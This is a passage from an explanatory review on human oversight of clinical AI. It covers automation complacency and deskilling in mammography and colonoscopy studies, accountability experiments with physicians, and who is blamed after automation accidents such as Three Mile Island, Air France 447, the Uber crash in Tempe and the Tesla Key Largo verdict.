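Even if the radiologist doesn't check the cases the AI clears, the radiologist and AI together outperform the radiologist alone. A trial that compares the pair with radiologists working without AI will therefore show an improvement in all three scenarios. Because the trial measures only the pair's combined performance, good results can't show how much the radiologist's check of cleared mammograms adds or whether that check was careful.

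PRAIM comes closer to separating the two. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if no one had read the mammograms tagged normal. In that scenario, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. When radiologists did read those mammograms, the detection rate was 17.6% higher. Human readings of more than half of all mammograms had therefore added very little to the number of cancers found. By contrast, radiologists found 204 cancers after an alert prompted them to reconsider a mammogram they had first dismissed.

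The software in both studies dates from 2021 to 2023. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist reads the lower-scoring group, and switching to the newer version would roughly halve the share of these cancers in that group. Patients would benefit, but the radiologist reading that group would see cancer even less often.

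### Why laboratory and trial results seem to disagree

When Taib's readers used the software, they caught far fewer of the cancers it missed, yet screening with AI in Germany and Sweden found more cancers overall. The two results are compatible because the fall applies only to cancers the software misses. In the invented example, the software misses only six, so a fall from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's experiment, would mean missing about two more cancers per 10,000 women, or 3% of all cancers. The software's other detections would easily outweigh that loss.

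MASAI's AI group had 53,043 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In a group that size, the same fall would mean about ten more missed cancers. The group had about 82 interval cancers. Ten of them could be due to poor checking, and the trial could not show it because every woman in the group had AI-supported reading.

The fall could also be larger or smaller in practice. Nearly a quarter of Taib's cases were cancers the software had missed. Ordinary readers rarely see one, so they might check even less. But many screening programmes have a second reader, which could make the fall smaller.

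Evans's method could settle much of this. Researchers could slip known cancers that the software had missed into ordinary worklists, show the "normal" tag on a random half of them, and compare how many the radiologists found in each half. None of the screening studies did this.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

Reliance on AI could also leave doctors less able to work without it. The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

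Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

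The result suggests that the doctors had lost some of their skill, or the habit of searching as thoroughly as before. Bainbridge had predicted something similar for plant operators. Automation complacency can't explain the result, because the software was off and the doctors knew they had to find the growths themselves.

The before-and-after design cannot rule out other explanations for the decline. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may differ from those examined before. For example, if doctors preferred to use AI on patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas to find. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed, and three months is too short to show whether the decline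 lasts. A stronger study would also follow similar centres without AI over the same months.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured how well doctors performed without AI after having used it. One person chose its sources and did not aim for a complete list, so it may have missed relevant studies.

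If the loss of skill is real and also occurs in radiology, it could lead radiologists to miss even more cancers on mammograms the AI has cleared. In the example, a careful radiologist was assumed to find 80% of the cancers that the software missed. After years of reading with AI, that radiologist might find fewer, even when searching every image for just as long.

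## Does holding clinicians responsible make them check more carefully?

Responsibility can shift in two ways when AI is used in a clinical decision. Clinicians may feel less responsible for the result because software helped produce it. Hospitals and software companies may also leave responsibility with clinicians who had no say in how the software works. Both could happen at once, with a doctor feeling only partly responsible for a decision that everyone else considers the doctor's alone.

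When other people blame a clinician, this raises questions of fairness and law. The clinician's own sense of responsibility matters more immediately, because people who feel less responsible for a decision may check it less.

Responsibility diffusion occurs when parties sharing a task each feel less responsible for it. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer may act like another member of the group, so that its user shifts responsibility onto it. She calls the resulting psychological distance a "moral buffer". Her main examples are weapons systems, and she presents the buffer as a possibility, not an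 experimental finding.

If clinicians do off-load responsibility in this way, an obvious remedy is to remind them that the decision is theirs, but there are other ways to hold a person to a decision. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, being prepared to explain one's actions to someone. A radiologist may have to explain very few of the reports they sign, though they are responsible for all of them.

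### Accountability in the flight simulator

In the experiment where students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, the students also answered a questionnaire about whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for two of their monitoring tasks. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and a higher one for commission errors.

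That fits responsibility diffusion, but students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, to a similar degree. Anyone who relies heavily on an aid will probably agree with both statements, so the answers may only measure reliance. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have used their answers to explain their performance to themselves.

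Skitka then tested whether a duty to check would help. 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they *could* check the aid's messages against the gauges and others that they *must*. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every message. Neither the duty nor the word significantly reduced omission or commission errors. Pairs did no better than people working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. The second member also had multiplication problems to do. Only teaching students about the two types of error beforehand helped. It reduced commission errors from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on omissions.

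Having to explain oneself afterwards seems to work better than being told to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students in the same kind of simulation that they would have to justify their performance. In Cummings's summary, accountable students made fewer errors of both types and performed better overall. However, errors fell only among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, not among those who had to answer for their speed or for the joystick task.

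A hospital could easily end up holding radiologists accountable for speed instead of accuracy. Their signature makes them responsible for a report's accuracy, but if their department tracks turnaround times every week, they will have to explain a slow week to their manager and may never be asked about a cancer they missed.

It is also unclear how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins points out that most experiments were short and took place with a researcher present, whom participants may have seen as an authority figure. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game alongside an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups played differently, but didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Telling people that nobody is recording their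 results may make them try less hard, so the difference in play may not come from accountability.

Professionals responded differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability in their cockpit experiment with 25 airline pilots, and it had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

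The experiment had so few pilots that it could have missed a moderate benefit. The link with feelings of accountability is only a correlation, which the researchers looked for after seeing the main result, and careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. Still, it is plausible that having to explain themselves would affect students more than pilots. Students otherwise have little reason to care about a simulated gauge, while airline pilots have spent their careers being responsible for passengers, so one more reminder would add little.

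### Who clinicians think is responsible

Like the pilots, most clinicians interviewed in several countries say that they should answer for an AI error. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, one participant said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that a colleague who trusts a machine's assessment is responsible if the patient then dies by suicide. Most of the AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) agreed that final responsibility lies with the clinician, although some thought it could move back to the developer if clinicians' training on when to use the tool was unclear.

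Clinicians can accept responsibility without considering it fair. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that they remain responsible for systems whose design and workings they don't control. One would have liked developers to share the responsibility but thought that unlikely. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a 2025 British study, a doctor asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers when the doctor signs the orders.

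Clinicians are much less sure about the legal details. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) analysed 46 requests for advice about AI that Canadian physicians made to a national medicolegal service between March 2023 and February 2025. The physicians were uncertain about their legal responsibility, privacy law and what to tell patients. Many of their questions were about scribes and other administrative tools, not diagnostic AI. Physicians who ask for legal advice are likely to be more worried or more careful than their colleagues, so these requests don't show how common the uncertainty is.

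The interviews contain little sign of responsibility diffusion, but interviews are a poor way to detect it. A doctor who tells an interviewer that the decision is always theirs may still feel, late in a long clinic, that the software has already dealt with a case. Some doctors in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025) worried that future doctors might feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. To detect such a change, researchers would have to ask clinicians straight after individual decisions, made with and without AI, how responsible they feel.

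A strong sense of responsibility could also make clinicians defer more, because accountability gives them a reason to prefer decisions they can defend, which are not always the ones they have checked most carefully. The physicians interviewed about psychiatry were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI recommendation. Suppose software flags a patient as likely to attempt suicide, but the psychiatrist judges the risk to be low after talking to the patient. If the psychiatrist is wrong, the ignored flag will be on record. A psychiatrist who worries about having to defend the decision may follow the flag against their own judgement.

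### An experiment with physicians

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liu and Wu tested whether statements about responsibility change what physicians do. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups in an online experiment and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination.

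Physicians in three of the groups first read and acknowledged a statement about how clinicians and AI developers divide responsibility. Physicians held all of the responsibility in the "full responsibility" group and shared it equally with developers in the "equal responsibility" group. In the "dynamic responsibility" group, physicians saw reminders of accountability when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received neither a statement nor reminders.

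For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went straight to the next case; otherwise, the physician could revise their own. Before finalising the answer, the physician also saw a prompt written for their group.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Calibration score (lower is better) |
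|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Liu and Wu suggest that pressure from liability may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases. But reading that statement on a screen did not put the physicians at risk of being sued, and if they were like those in the interviews, they already believed it. The interval also includes both a benefit and a harm of several percentage points.

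The equal group did worse than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dynamic group did significantly better than each of the other three. Its physicians averaged a little over one more correct diagnosis in ten cases, which would be a large improvement if it carried over to ordinary work.

Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. The researchers rescaled the confidence ratings from 1–7 to 0–1, counted a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and took the distance between the two numbers. A physician who gives a rating of 7 scores 0 if the diagnosis is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A rating of 4 scores 0.5 either way.

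The published averages are hard to reconcile with scoring each case like this. The dynamic group got 28% of its final diagnoses wrong, so to average 0.04, its physicians would have had to give every correct diagnosis a 7 and the wrong ones less than a 2 on average. Presumably the calculation compared each physician's average confidence with their share of correct answers. By that method, a physician who was 70% confident in every diagnosis and right 70% of the time would get a perfect score even if they couldn't tell which diagnoses were wrong.

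A calibration score can also improve just because accuracy does. If the physicians' calibration errors were all overconfidence, average confidence was nearly the same in the control group (about 0.74) and the dynamic group (about 0.76), but the dynamic group was right more often. Its better calibration may therefore just reflect its higher accuracy. The equal group is more worrying because the same calculation puts its average confidence at 0.88, the highest of the four groups, while its accuracy was the lowest.

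### Closer checking or more agreement?

Liu and Wu suggest that reminders at the moment of disagreement led physicians to verify the diagnosis more carefully. But physicians in the dynamic group also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, their diagnoses could have improved simply because they deferred to it more.

Final accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose physicians and an AI disagree in 100 cases. The AI is right in 70, the physicians are right in 20, and both are wrong in the other 10.

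| Physicians | Switch to the AI when it is right | Switch to the AI when they were right themselves | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 28 of 70 | 8 of 20 | 40 |
| With a reminder, giving in more often | 42 of 70 | 12 of 20 | 50 |
| With a reminder, checking more closely | 34 of 70 | 4 of 20 | 50 |

Both groups of physicians improve by ten cases, but the rate of wrongful switching rises from 40% to 60% in one group and falls to 20% in the other. With a less accurate AI, the physicians who give in to it more often would soon do worse than they did without the reminder.

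The published results don't include GPT-5.2's own accuracy or the rate of wrongful switching, but the researchers could calculate both because they recorded each physician's first and final diagnoses and the AI's diagnosis.

The equal group's results are harder to explain by deference to a good AI. Its physicians also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more than the control group did, and did not differ significantly from the dynamic group on either measure. Yet their final accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than the dynamic group's. Switching to the answers of a model that is usually right should have raised their accuracy too. GPT-5.2 may have been wrong fairly often and the dynamic group better at recognising when, which would support Liu and Wu. Or the equal group may have started out worse by chance. The accuracy of first diagnoses did not differ significantly between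 the groups, but with 24 physicians in each, the study could have missed a gap of several points.

Responsibility diffusion is just as uncertain as an explanation for the equal group's poor result. Liu and Wu did not ask physicians how responsible they felt, and they acknowledge that diffusion is only a plausible explanation. Their closest measure was how much credit physicians took for the diagnoses. Physicians in the equal group took less credit, but so did those in the dynamic group, who were the most accurate. If a weaker sense of ownership made the equal group's diagnoses worse, it should have done the same to the dynamic group's.

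Both groups also reported a lower mental workload than the others. That is surprising if the dynamic group was checking more carefully, although a well-timed reminder might save effort by showing people where to concentrate.

The dynamic group's advantage over the control group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004) and would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing four groups with one another. But it comes from one small experiment with no real patients. The researchers publicly preregistered their plan before collecting data, but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor allowed this because the risk of bias seemed low, and advised readers to be careful about claims of effectiveness. The dynamic group's reminders also differed from the other groups' prompts in wording and timing, so the study can't show which of these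 mattered.

Even if the reminders make physicians check more closely, they can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In every group, a physician who had reached the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-5.2 went straight to the next case. Such shared errors may be common. When the lung pathology model was wrong in the Guangzhou trial, the pathologists had usually been wrong without it too. If their unaided answers mostly matched the model's, a reminder triggered by disagreement would not have appeared for most of the model's errors.

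Such reminders would also be largely limited to two-pass reading, because software can detect a disagreement only if the clinician has recorded a judgement before seeing the AI output.

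## What is a moral crumple zone, and when is blame misplaced?

Most of the clinicians in those interviews expected to answer for an AI error. Whether they should depends partly on how much control they had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often misjudge an operator's control after an accident involving automation. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by folding in a crash and absorbing the force of the impact. Elish thinks the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology instead. The operator takes the moral and legal consequences of a failure they had limited control over, and the technology keeps its reputation.

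A moral crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to intend it. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Elish argues that responsibility hasn't spread across many people and machines the way control has.

The way regulators certify autopilots has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot as a combined system, although they fly the plane together.

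Press coverage can then fix the blame on the operator in people's minds. Reporters can name the operator within days, but investigators may take months to find a design fault.

### What the operators did wrong

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In Elish's account, it began when maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, which let cooling water drain away. Backup water couldn't get through because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

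The control-room operators made things much worse. They thought there was too much water in the system, so they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

However, the operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

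Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". That may well be true, but the accident would probably also have been minor if the operators had had a proper gauge. Both the mistake and the missing gauge were necessary for the disaster, so anyone who calls only one of them the cause is choosing which to blame.

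Air France 447 is a harder case for Elish, because she accepts that its pilots had enough information to save the aircraft. When ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer dropped the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the plane. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly with its nose too high. Pilots learn to recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots at the controls raised it and kept raising it, even though a recorded voice was announcing a stall. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

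The cockpit design made this mistake harder to correct. At one point, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's input. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

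French investigators described the equipment and training as well as the crew's mistakes, while American headlines concentrated on the pilots. For both accidents, much of Elish's evidence of misplaced blame therefore comes from news coverage rather than official findings. She says she is studying how the public sees fault, not legal liability, although she thinks public perception can influence liability. She also chose her own examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often blame falls on the wrong person.

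In one of her examples, from medicine, blame fell on the machine rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake", and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the software. A missed tumour also tends to come to light slowly, which might give a hospital time to examine the software before anyone blames the radiologist. But the image stays on file, and anyone who looks at it later will see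 what the radiologist could have seen.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

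The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

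The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second without braking or alerting the driver, because its engineers worried about violent braking after false alarms. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the software began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had not allowed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

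The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, but one who relied on the car's alert could not have. Investigators found that the driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg from 350 feet away, when the car's sensors first detected her. At the braking rate police estimated for that road, the car would have needed about 70 feet to stop. That would have left an attentive driver 280 feet, or around four seconds, to react.

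Uber had also removed several protections that might have made up for an inattentive driver:

- The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, automatic braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
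- Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.
- A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the footage. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber knew that phones were a problem, because in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using them.

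The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, puts more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

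The investigators described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to recognise and control that risk. This use of the term is sensible because it treats complacency as something an employer should plan for. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the NTSB accepted that monitors inevitably lose vigilance but still named the monitor as the probable cause. Like Dekker and Hollnagel, he considers complacency a folk concept that attributes the fault to a person's state of mind. He argues on the Visual Expert website that people who supervise automation can't be held to the same standard of vigilance as ordinary drivers.

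Green is right that the job was badly designed for a human. The driver had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. But that doesn't fully explain her behaviour that night. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she hadn't simply drifted off after a long period of monotony. Her employer had also banned phones. Her experience of the software may have made her complacent enough to think she could get away with using one, but she also chose to break a rule whose purpose she knew.

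Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020, they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Vasquez had the least influence over how the car worked, but she was the only person convicted, although Arizona suspended Uber's testing and the company closed its Tempe operation.

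### A jury that divided the blame

A crash in Florida led to a different result. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked vehicle whose occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

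McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury found the company 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award into $42.6 million in compensation for Tesla's share of the harm and $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of the money was meant to punish Tesla's conduct.

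In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety, as Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's lawyer argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

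Even if the appeals court reverses the award, the case shows that a jury can blame a careless driver and a manufacturer together. It doesn't refute Elish, who never claimed that every operator becomes a crumple zone. The jury also decided more than six years after the crash, with evidence that newspaper readers don't have in the first week. We can't compare the outcome directly with Tempe, where the driver faced a criminal charge, because a criminal court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide responsibility into percentages.

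### A test for misplaced blame

Elish doesn't provide a rule for deciding when blame is misplaced, but these accidents suggest four questions about the person who failed to prevent the harm:

1. Did they have the information they needed to notice the error?
2. Did they have time to act on it?
3. Did they have the authority to act, including the authority to slow or stop the work?
4. Did they have a realistic chance of catching the error, given how competent and careful people perform in the same position?

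The blame a person received is misplaced when it is out of proportion to what these answers justify, so someone can deserve some of the blame and still be a moral crumple zone for the rest.

The fourth question is separate from the others because someone can have information, time and authority and still be unlikely to succeed. The Volvo test drivers who crashed while looking straight at the object are an example. Without the fourth question, a company could pass the test by printing a warning in the manual.

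| | Three Mile Island operators | Air France 447 pilots | Tempe safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Misleading; no direct gauge of the water level | Enough, but with confusing warnings | A clear view of the road |
| Time | Hours | About four minutes | About four seconds to react, if watching |
| Authority | Over the pumps, but not the design or maintenance | Over the aircraft | Over the car, but not the staffing or software |
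| Realistic chance | Poor while the readings were wrong | Fair, but reduced by panic and lack of practice | Good if attentive, but the job made attention hard to sustain |
| Blame | Early headlines | Headlines | The only criminal conviction |

The Three Mile Island operators are the clearest example of a moral crumple zone, because they acted on wrong information. The Tempe driver is the hardest to excuse, but her share of the punishment still looks too large, because Uber chose to rely on a single monitor, knew that some monitors used their phones, and rarely checked on them.

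Suppose a radiologist has four hours to sign off 240 chest X-rays that AI software has cleared, or one minute for each. One X-ray shows a small tumour partly hidden behind the heart. The radiologist signs it off as normal, and a year later the patient has advanced lung cancer.

The radiologist had all the information in the image. But suppose the manufacturer's own tests had shown that the software often missed tumours behind the heart, and nobody had told the radiologist. They would then have lacked a warning that could have helped them decide where to look.

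They could have spent five minutes on this X-ray, but nothing distinguished it from the other 239, and five minutes on each would have taken 20 hours. They had the authority to overrule the software on any image, but they couldn't shorten the list or hide the software's "normal" label while they looked.

To estimate whether the radiologist had a realistic chance, the hospital could slip the same X-ray into the ordinary lists of ten other radiologists, with the same label and time limit. If nine of them find the tumour, the first radiologist deserves much of the blame. If only three do, most competent colleagues would have made the same mistake.

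The second result could mean that the tumour is hard to see or that the whole department has become careless. To help tell which, the hospital could ask ten more radiologists to read the X-ray without the label or the time pressure. If eight of them find the tumour, it was visible enough, and much of the difference between three and eight comes from the conditions the hospital set. Groups of ten are too small to give precise rates, but a rough comparison is better than asking an expert who already knows where the tumour is whether it was obvious.

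A hospital that disciplines the radiologist after a miss like that, but leaves the list and the label unchanged, is using the radiologist as a moral crumple zone. Shortening the list, reporting the miss to the manufacturer and asking the radiologist to review the case would leave the radiologist with a fairer share of the responsibility.

Now suppose the computer log shows that the radiologist signed all 240 X-rays in 20 minutes, or five seconds each. They had nearly four hours and didn't use them, so the time limit is no excuse. This radiologist is much more like the driver in Tempe. The hospital might still share the blame if its logs had shown the same pattern for months and no manager had looked.

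### Are clinicians becoming liability sinks?

A clinician can also be held legally liable for a failure. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare a clinician in this position to a heat sink, the piece of metal that draws unwanted heat away from a computer chip. Lawton leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, England, and lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

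In a common arrangement, software recommends a treatment and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with their own decision. For example, software might recommend insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and may doubt their own judgement because of the recommendation. But guidance from NHS England requires a professional to make the final decision and says that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

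Lawton and colleagues think injured patients will usually find it easier to sue the clinician than the software company. To win against the company, a patient may have to prove a defect in a system that even experts struggle to interpret. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer normally pays, so there is money to collect. Software companies may also use their contracts to prevent clinicians from recovering a share of the damages from them.

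A lawsuit can harm a clinician even when the employer pays, because the claim still depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* notes that this harm can be both professional and personal. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harm to a patient can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They usually cope partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it.

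The paper's evidence for this risk is legal reasoning and a comparison with cars, not cases in which courts held clinicians liable for AI errors. The comparison is also imperfect. In the Tesla crashes that Lawton and colleagues cite, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A radiologist or a doctor prescribing insulin nearly always has longer, so they are usually better off than the driver on the second question of the test.

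Many people would say that clinicians should carry this responsibility anyway, because they have years of training, a duty to the patient and the power to reject the software's recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, takes this position for tools that assist clinicians, because their users are fully capable of assessing the case independently. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that patients trust physicians, not software, to act in their interests. A patient whose doctor approved the wrong drug without reading the chart would be right to feel let down, even if software had recommended it.

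This objection is strong when the clinician didn't do the checking that the job allowed. But it assumes that a clinician who can assess a case independently will probably still manage to do so with the software's answer on the screen. In Taib's experiment, experienced readers caught far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than they had alone, although their training was the same both times.

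Lawton and colleagues partly accept the objection. They think clinicians should be comfortable with liability for decisions they really understand and control. They would therefore prefer software that gives clinicians information, such as the likely effect of each treatment, instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. They consider most current radiology AI close to this approach because it highlights areas and possible diagnoses without completing the report. That seems too optimistic, because the software in Taib's experiment also highlighted areas without completing the report.

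The power to refuse is also limited. A radiologist can easily reject the software's result for one X-ray, but refusing to use the software at all is much harder if the department has planned its staffing around one minute per image. The duty to the patient is a reason to object to such a schedule, and a radiologist who never objected deserves some criticism. But managers decide whether to change the schedule, so they should be held responsible for the errors it makes likely.

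Holding the clinician solely liable may also make the software worse. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that developers who are not liable for wrong outputs have no incentive to improve a product beyond what profit requires. This slightly overstates the problem, because hospitals can stop buying a tool that embarrasses them. But a hospital that treats each missed tumour as one radiologist's mistake may not notice that the tool keeps missing the same kind of tumour.

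## Whom do mock jurors and the public blame when a clinician and an AI err?

Elish drew much of her evidence of misplaced blame from news coverage, which can't show how people would judge the same accident if the operator had more control. Experiments can come closer by giving participants a short description of a case, known as a vignette, changing a detail for some of them and comparing their judgements. In medical studies, participants are usually laypeople acting as jurors in a lawsuit against a doctor.

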